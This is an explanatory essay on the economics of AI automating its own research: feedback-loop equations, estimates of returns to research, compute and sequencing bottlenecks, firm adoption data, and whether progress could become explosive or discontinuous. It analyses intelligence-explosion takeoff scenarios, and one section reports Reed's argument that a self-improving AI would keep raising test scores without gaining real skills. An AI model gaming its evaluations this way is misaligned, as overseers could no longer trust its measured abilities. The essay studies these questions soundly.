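The simplest model represents AI capability as a single level. That level depends on the computing power used in training and on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. More capable AI helps find better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable. This software feedback loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at other work, such as selling insurance.

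Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability in two. Better algorithms raise both narrow capability, C₁, and broad capability, C₂. C₁ feeds back into the search for better algorithms. C₂ raises economic output and has no further effect on the loop. Progress in algorithms accelerates, with no additional people or chips, if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the brackets rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the direct effect of past progress, which may make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The product covers the feedback loop through narrow capability. The formula doesn't include C₂, so AI research could accelerate no matter how slowly AI's other skills improved.

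Cunningham and colleagues add another term to the sum, the superelasticity, which measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as the algorithms improve. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the new sum has to exceed 1. Suppose the original sum is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, so the new sum is 0.9. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%. AI would still get better at ordinary work, but more and more slowly, while AI research sped up.

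They suggest this could happen if larger training runs were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data held it back in other areas. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though they call the clean division between the two a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would plausibly include mathematics and a lot of programming, so its economic effects would be noticeable but uneven.

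There is little evidence on whether the superelasticity is negative. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero for capabilities as a whole, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, have risen at a steady rate as training runs have grown. But benchmarks tend to test tasks whose answers can be marked, so the index could keep rising at a steady rate while AI fell behind at work such as managing a hotel.

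### The Goodhart singularity

Progress in AI research might do little for work such as hotel management. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that it's impossible to get good at most things without practice, and that a laboratory can't provide that practice on its own. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at the laboratory's tests without gaining the skills those tests are meant to measure. Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, but he argues for them carefully.

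He starts from how companies now train models. They build environments, which are artificial tasks that a model can attempt many times for a score. Mechanize, a company that makes environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix a single failure that somebody has noticed in a leading model. If practice on a few tasks made models good at everything, companies would need less of this piecemeal work.

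Reed also thinks that most jobs provide little material for building an environment. The internet is full of advice about negotiating but has few complete records of negotiations and their results. Training AI on the advice is like training a chess program on commentary rather than on games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

Reed argues that the common answer, that future AI will need far fewer examples to learn from, doesn't help when there are no examples. He doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either, because an AI that has never done a job can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until a product is on sale, such as how many people will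 want a new kind of holiday, because the customers haven't decided yet.

If Reed is right, the two causes of lag are linked. AI gets the practice it needs by working in the economy, so a firm that delays using AI also delays AI's improvement at that firm's work. Less unused ability would therefore build up than in the insurance example, where the AI was fully ready before the ban ended.

His argument is weaker for office work than for most other work. As he acknowledges, a laboratory can use AI for its own programming and for some of its own legal, marketing and communications work. Its lawyers and marketing staff can give AI real tasks and correct the results. A laboratory could also build factories and pay people to wear cameras while they work, although Reed points out that this would be expensive and happen at the pace of the real economy.

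Automated research might also produce the missing training environments. If an engineer takes a week to build one environment, ten thousand equally good and fast AI engineers could build ten thousand a week. Cunningham and colleagues, too, think AI could help design future environments. This would remove the shortage of engineers, but not the shortage of good scoring. If the score in a simulated negotiation rewards the wrong behaviour, training on ten thousand versions of it would reinforce that behaviour.

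A better reply to Reed is that automated researchers could create AI that learns on the job. If it could learn to run a hotel within a week, it wouldn't need to know how before it left the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example of narrow progress spreading, in which a system working to improve its benchmark scores might discover methods that let AI learn from very few examples and keep learning during use. Reed answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best. They would, but a laboratory already has quite a varied set, and it doesn't need a problem from every occupation to find out which methods learn faster.

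Reed's own analogy is compatible with a short lag. He spends weeks planning for a twelve-hour board game, then finds five minutes in that his plans are useless, which shows how little preparation can do without practice. But he plays rarely, and somebody who played every week would improve. Thousands of copies of an AI system, all working for customers and learning from each other's mistakes, might need only a short period of practice. Their ability would still lag at first, but the lag would end soon after people started using AI widely.

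There is little evidence on whether skill at easily checked tasks transfers to other tasks, and it is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI generally outperforms people on optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but has low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Debugging is closely related to optimising code, so transfer seems to be limited even within AI research. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by AI and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Research decisions are harder to score than code, but the models' judgement improved while their programming did. Better programming may not have caused the better judgement, since Anthropic could have trained its models on both.

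To test directly whether training in AI research improves a model's other work, researchers could give one of two copies of a model extra training in AI research and have customers judge both at unrelated work. Comparing successive generations of models can't isolate the effect of that training, because laboratories change many things at once.

The gap between narrow and broad capabilities may not get very large. A short programming task is easy to check, but a months-long project may have no clear score until the end, and the people who asked for it may have been vague about what they wanted. To learn such work, AI would have to cope with rare and unclear feedback, which also makes many other jobs hard to learn. This fits Erdil's view that AI research isn't much easier to automate than other remote work. If he is right, AI would become able to do AI research and other office work at about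 the same time. Other work would then lag mainly because people were slow to use AI for it, and unused ability would build up.

### What the figures on use and output show

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%. Between 20% and 23% of all firms expected to be using AI within six months.

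Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about use "in any business function". A furniture maker that used AI only for advertising might have answered no in October and yes in December. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring growth before the change, and finds that the share of firms using AI rose 68% in the year to September 2025. The new question may still miss some use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* points out that a European survey, which asks about eight specific technologies, may capture use that a single general question misses.

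The estimate that about 18% of firms use AI also gives a large firm and a corner shop equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025.

These figures don't show why the other firms don't use AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026) found both obstacles to using AI and doubts about its ability. Some firms wanted to use it but cited regulations, costs, a lack of time for training and not knowing how to begin. Others had decided against it because they doubted its accuracy, though they may have been wrong about what it could do.

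The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still did, and AI had led to job cuts at only 2% of firms. About 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau surveyed replied, so the estimates could be wrong if AI users were more or less likely to reply. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the small firms surveyed in a Goldman Sachs entrepreneurship programme used AI in August 2026, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Such shallow use could mean that firms haven't reorganised yet, or that AI is only good enough to help with a few tasks.

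The Census survey provides some evidence about whether firms had suddenly started to use a large stock of unused AI ability. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans with what they later did. At the end of 2025, slightly more than a fifth of firms planned to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. With such a sudden start, use would probably have exceeded plans by more. But the comparison covers only whether a firm used AI at all, so firms that already used it could have started using it far more without affecting the result.

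Output has risen much less than the use of AI. *Firm Data on AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. AI raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over those three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, although 60% expected no effect at their own firm.

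Most of these firms had adopted AI, so refusing to use it can't be the main reason for the small gains. But the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and their staff may not have used it much more. Either weak AI or light use would explain the small gains. The three years ended in 2025, before the most capable agents existed, so the survey can't show whether the AI of late 2026 would do more in the same firms.

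In a more recent McKinsey survey, of 1,719 participants in May and June 2026, the share of large companies using AI agents beyond small trials had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. Of the respondents, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's profits before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

The difference between personal gains and profits suggests that AI can do useful things that firms fail to turn into money. About 6% of respondents reported large gains, and their organisations stood out for having redesigned their work around AI. If other firms could buy the same AI systems, their smaller gains probably had more to do with how they used AI than with what it could do. But well-run firms may be better at both redesigning their work and making money, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.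 Profits are also an imperfect measure of output. If every firm in an industry cut its costs, competition might force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

Software development provides more detailed evidence, because its stages leave separate records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete made about 40% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The gains shrink at each later stage of the work:

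| What developers produced | Level after adopting all three tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people have to review and combine what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra human effort. If code and human review had equal weight in this type of formula and the amount of review stayed fixed, doubling the code would raise finished output by about 21%. Producing 2.8 times as much code would raise it by about 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

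AI's limited ability seems to have been part of what held developers back at the coding stage, since the effects track the release dates of major models. Later stages are harder to interpret. People may review AI's code because AI can't yet judge it reliably, or because their teams haven't allowed AI to approve its own work. An elasticity of 0.25 fits both explanations. It also describes how developers worked with these tools between 2022 and 2026, and the limit it implies could rise a great deal if AI took over reviewing.

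*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in American Python code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that this raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that the gain came entirely from experienced programmers, even though beginners used AI more. This could be because beginners had not learned to use a capable tool, or because the tool made mistakes that only experts could fix.

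Finished software also has to attract users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, which would mean that AI can't yet make many that people want. Or people may take a long time to discover good ones. Current data can't distinguish between these explanations, but later data might. If the 2025 applications gain users over time, slow discovery was the obstacle. If they never do, but applications built with newer models succeed quickly, the obstacle was AI's limited ability.

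## When automated research accelerates by itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Good was too certain that an explosion would follow. A better AI is a better researcher, but the discoveries left for it are harder because its predecessors have already made the easier ones. Whether research speeds up once AI does all of it depends on which effect is larger.

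### The software feedback loop

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that a laboratory gets from a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists have long applied to innovation:

dS/dt = c × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here dS/dt is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. β (beta) determines how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

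Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

While people do the research, L rises only when laboratories hire. If hiring stopped, software would keep improving, but its growth rate would fall a little with each improvement. To keep growth steady, laboratories have to multiply L by 2^(β/λ) every time S doubles. Laboratories have been hiring quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading ones grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025.

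If AI does all the research and the laboratory gets no more chips, L is proportional to S, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time S doubles. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, keeping the pace steady through one doubling of software efficiency takes 59% more researchers. The doubling provides 100% more, so the pace rises. If r is 0.8, keeping it steady takes about 138% more, so research slows down even though AI does all of it. It might still be much faster than human research for a while if the AI researchers greatly outnumbered the people they replaced.

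This is a special case of the condition for narrow capabilities in the previous section. Past progress contributes 1 − β to that condition's sum, and the loop through AI's research ability contributes λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

### How long a tenfold acceleration takes

An r above 1 doesn't say how quickly research accelerates. In this model the growth rate g itself rises at a rate of (λ − β) × g². If it starts at g₀, the pace becomes ten times as fast after

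t = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × g₀)

If λ = 1 and r = 1.5, β is two-thirds. If software initially grows at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, enough to triple annually, its growth rate increases tenfold in about 2.5 years. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, β is one-third. The difference between λ and β is half as large, so the same acceleration takes about 4.9 years.

Chan and colleagues get about 1.5 years, although their r is lower, at about 1.39. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. The table compares their case with the two above and with a variant of theirs that has λ = 1 but the same r and first doubling time.

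| λ | β | r | First doubling of S | Time until the pace is tenfold | Total improvement in S by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 6.8 months | 29 months | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 7.1 months | 59 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |

About two-thirds of the gap between 29 months and 17 comes from the faster start, and the rest from the larger difference between λ and β. The λ of 1.40 is questionable because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some effort. Capping λ at 1 adds about six months, so the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the higher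 value.

The last column matters more, because the pace can rise tenfold only if software has enough room left to improve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Getting 370 times as much out of the same chips may be feasible, but getting a million times as much is much less likely, so in the second case the acceleration might well end before the pace had risen tenfold.

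These calculations also start from today's pace, although full automation could provide a very large workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

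That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that laboratories would use none of their chips to serve customers. The extra labour would also arrive over the years in which laboratories automated their research, so part of the speed-up would come before full automation. But even with λ at 0.5, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 32 times as fast. Either full automation would speed up progress much more than the table suggests, or the equation fails when labour increases that much.

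### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues took their λ and β from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and averaged the central estimates for three subfields of AI. Those estimates put r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which each have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third is entirely above 1.

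Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose work helped, but a wider definition would count people whose work didn't, so the error could be in either direction.

A more serious problem is that laboratories were getting more chips throughout the period the data cover. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower when the stock of chips is fixed, as the software feedback loop assumes.

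The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. In the derivation, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the historical data show how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. A laboratory could use that saving to train a more capable researcher. To convert that gain in ability into a number of researchers, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion to the saving, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

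So r is probably near 1, but the data don't show whether it is above or below. This uncertainty matters more than the difference between 17 and 29 months.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already accelerating its own progress. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Unlike r as Chan and colleagues use it, research effort here includes chips. Cunningham and colleagues have both efficiency and effort tripling each year, so the return is 1.
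2. The second quantity is the increase in research effort that comes from AI one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The third is the effect of better algorithms on that index, which they put at about 6.5. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

Progress accelerates with no extra people or chips if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. Tripling efficiency adds seven points, which triple research effort at about 15% a point, compounded continuously. With a return of 1, the tripled effort is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time.

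They had almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported being four times as productive with Claude, the disputed figure discussed earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about elevenfold to reach the threshold.

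Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's tasks, while research effort includes chips as well. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work contributes a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

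The loop could be closer to the threshold than this, because the 9% is an average over the whole period and AI has probably helped more with each release. If the first eight points made engineers only 20% more productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the gain, each of those later points raised productivity by about 15%. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below 9%. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to running AI for coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

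The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and we can infer little from it about 2027. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. Forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025. METR asked them whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8%. Neither group had seen how much AI would do inside laboratories in 2026.

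### Adding the rest of the economy

If AI raises output, companies can buy more chips, and AI can help design better ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their model, growth becomes "explosive" (the growth rate keeps rising) if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

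To make this exact, they put the strength of every link into a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which the accumulation of one thing, such as chips, speeds up when there is 1% more of another, such as better software. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to AI and show that it holds when three contributions add up to more than 1:

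- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This is the software feedback loop.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training chips and data, which make AI more capable.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

Both economic contributions are multiplied by the percentage by which output rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. If AI stayed inside laboratories and added nothing to output, they would be zero, and only the software loop would remain. (Output here can also mean one company's revenue, which may grow long before the economy does.)

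Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, a date at which its equations give infinite growth.

The 5% is strikingly small. People could still do nearly all other work, as they would if the obstacles in the previous section held. The effect of a small push from the economy depends on how strong the software loop already is. As an invented example, suppose the software loop contributes exactly 1, which by itself would keep progress at a steady pace. An extra 0.1 from the economic loops would then make progress accelerate. If the software loop contributed only 0.6, the same 0.1 would bring the sum to 0.7, and growth would still fade.

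The six years is the time until a singularity, while the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate is the time until the pace is tenfold, so the two can't be compared directly. But Cunningham and colleagues do expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If r for software is clearly above 1, most of the acceleration could be over before the economic loops had much effect. The economic loops matter most if r for software is slightly below 1.

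### Chips for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips didn't, many researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

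How much this matters depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the laboratory's largest training run. With a fixed stock of chips, both take as many chips as before. Better algorithms make both more effective, but the laboratory can't run more experiments than it could last year. Suppose instead that an experiment only has to train a model to a fixed standard, such as that of a model from 2019. Each doubling of efficiency then halves the computing power an experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow as fast as the number of AI researchers.

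*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how well laboratories can replace one with the other. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

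The main reply is that researchers can already predict quite a lot about large models from very small ones, and that AI could find better ways to do so. AI could also look for improvements that need little testing, or choose its experiments more carefully. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers and few chips would have a strong reason to try all three.

But small experiments may mislead researchers about how much a new algorithm would improve the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for initial training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale, but 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. They also give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either algorithm quality (A) or T, whichever is smaller. In that example, once A exceeds T, a better algorithm adds nothing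 to capability until the laboratory increases training compute.

They suggest a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Laboratories expected to have many more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, laboratories might look for and find other kinds of algorithms. This is plausible but untested, because no leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long.

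AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. The software loop eases this tradeoff by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs, but it doesn't remove it.

Limited computing power for experiments seems to be the most serious obstacle to the software loop, and a survey should be a fairly cheap way to learn more about it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, the obstacle is small. A more expensive test would randomly give some teams extra labour, perhaps from AI, and others extra computing power.

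### Work in sequence and work that resists automation

In the basic equation, labour can always make up for other shortages. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. This can't hold for arbitrarily many researchers, because some problems have to be solved in order. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next can't run both at once, however many colleagues she has.

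Philip Trammell develops this objection in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that the usual equations may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked the equations against growth of a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth at double-digit rates or higher.

But AI researchers could be faster as well as more numerous. An AI that thinks through each step in a tenth of the time finishes a chain of steps in a tenth of the time, apart from any waiting. A limit on parallel work would also have to be fairly low to prevent a large acceleration. If the fastest possible pace were fifty times today's, progress could still become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today,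 or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. If so, progress isn't obviously close to the limit already, although we can't infer how much more researchers would add from how much would be lost with fewer.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, if people keep doing 10% of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast. Reducing the human share to 1% raises the limit to a hundred times. Acceleration can therefore continue only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would constrain progress.

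The bottleneck may also lie outside the research workflow, in a part of the software that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI improves. If each uses half the compute, AI can eventually cut the total by half but no further. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. If code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double the code's speed.

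They expect AI to help most where testing an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new designs, which take many resources to test. An early acceleration could therefore be brief. To find out, a laboratory would have to look at which parts of its software were improving, because the overall pace would at first rise in the same way whether AI was improving everything or only one part with little room left to improve.

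Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because so much of the work can be scored automatically.

### Training time and equations that reach infinity

Training a new model can take three months or more, and a laboratory can't use the model for research until training ends. By the end of the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, or nearly six times during a three-month training run. The calculation can hold only if much of the improvement can happen without a new training run, or if the runs become much shorter.

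Laboratories can, to some extent, both keep improving a model they have already trained, for instance with further practice on research tasks, and use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. If training becomes four times as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

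Ord shows that this delay also changes which equations lead to a singularity. In the basic model, any r above 1 does. With λ = 1, r = 1.5 and a starting growth rate of 1.1, software efficiency becomes infinite after 2.7 years, about three months after progress reaches ten times its initial pace. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord argues that the infinity depends on treating feedback as continuous, as if each improvement began to help with research as soon as it was made.

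He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. If it is always three months, then by any given date the loop has run a finite number of times, and each run has added a finite amount. There is therefore no singularity, even if each improvement is enormously larger than the last.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into 24 months, and even a constant improvement in each round is enough for a singularity. If the rounds instead take twelve months, six, four, three and so on (twelve months divided by the number of the round), they also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, so they can't produce a singularity.

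Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its software tools within seconds, but doing so repeatedly would soon stop helping if the underlying model never changed. A new training method may take months to produce a better model, and a new generation of chip-making equipment may take decades. He therefore expects a strong feedback loop to normally produce growth that is faster than exponential, but without a singularity.

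In the outcome he finds plausible, AI first progresses exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. It stops climbing once the generation time can't fall any further, and progress continues exponentially at machine speed. Later, progress levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

The speed of the machine-speed phase depends on how much each round improves software as well as how long the round takes. If every round took two weeks and improved software by 10%, software would improve about twelvefold in a year. That is a little over twice today's exponential growth rate, if software now improves threefold a year. If each two-week round doubled it, software would improve 67 million-fold in a year, though some other limit would probably stop it first. A minimum time per round rules out a singularity in both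 cases, but it keeps the acceleration modest only in the first.

A singularity in one measure also doesn't have to mean unlimited ability. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system's error rate on one kind of task falls to zero. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete are somewhat similar, since an infinite value would mean only that AI could reliably do the kinds of task METR tests. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Software efficiency has the same limitation, because AI could become very cheap to run and still be poor at work its training hadn't prepared it for.

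One also cannot tell from a period of rising growth whether a singularity would follow. Ord imagines a measure of AI's intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the basic equation, growth that speeds up like this always ends in a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite, though after a year it would be about 310 times its starting value.

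## How steady progress inside a laboratory becomes a jump outside

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI research takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast. Progress is quick but continuous, so a researcher inside the laboratory would see the systems get a little better each week, with the weekly improvements slowly growing. People outside can use only what the laboratory releases. If it releases nothing until the end, they get all 17 months of progress at once.

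### Breaks in level, pace and effects

People use "discontinuous" for at least three kinds of break:

- In a jump in level, AI's ability goes from one value to a much higher one without passing through the values between.
- In a sudden change of pace, ability passes through every value but starts growing at a different rate. A graph of it has a bend and no gap.
- In a jump in effects, something in the wider world, such as output or employment, changes abruptly, whatever ability is doing.

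The software feedback loop by itself produces at most a sudden change in the pace of progress, because research determines how fast software improves, and the level of software on any date is the sum of past improvements. If a laboratory increased its number of AI researchers a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.5, progress would become about 32 times as fast, but a day later the laboratory would be only about a month ahead of where it would have been. If it automated its research one task at a time, even the pace would rise gradually.

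Progress in real laboratories is less smooth than this, because each new model finishes training on a particular day. If progress is ten times as fast and a laboratory completes one major model every three months, even the staff will see each model improve on the last by what used to take 2.5 years. A missing ingredient of the kind Yudkowsky expected would also cause a jump in level. The loop might speed up its discovery but would not itself cause the jump.

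The effects of AI can jump even when neither its abilities nor their rate of improvement does. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* considers what happens if firms take less time to adopt more advanced AI. In an invented example, firms need five years to start using the AI of 2027 but only one year to start using the AI of 2031. Both come into use in 2032, so firms get four years of progress at once, even though AI improved steadily and its developers released everything immediately.

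In historical data, jumps in the level of a technology and changes in its pace of progress tend to occur together. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 technological trends AI Impacts studied had a fairly sharp change of pace. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, a ceramic superconductor found in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the temperature at which materials superconduct. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

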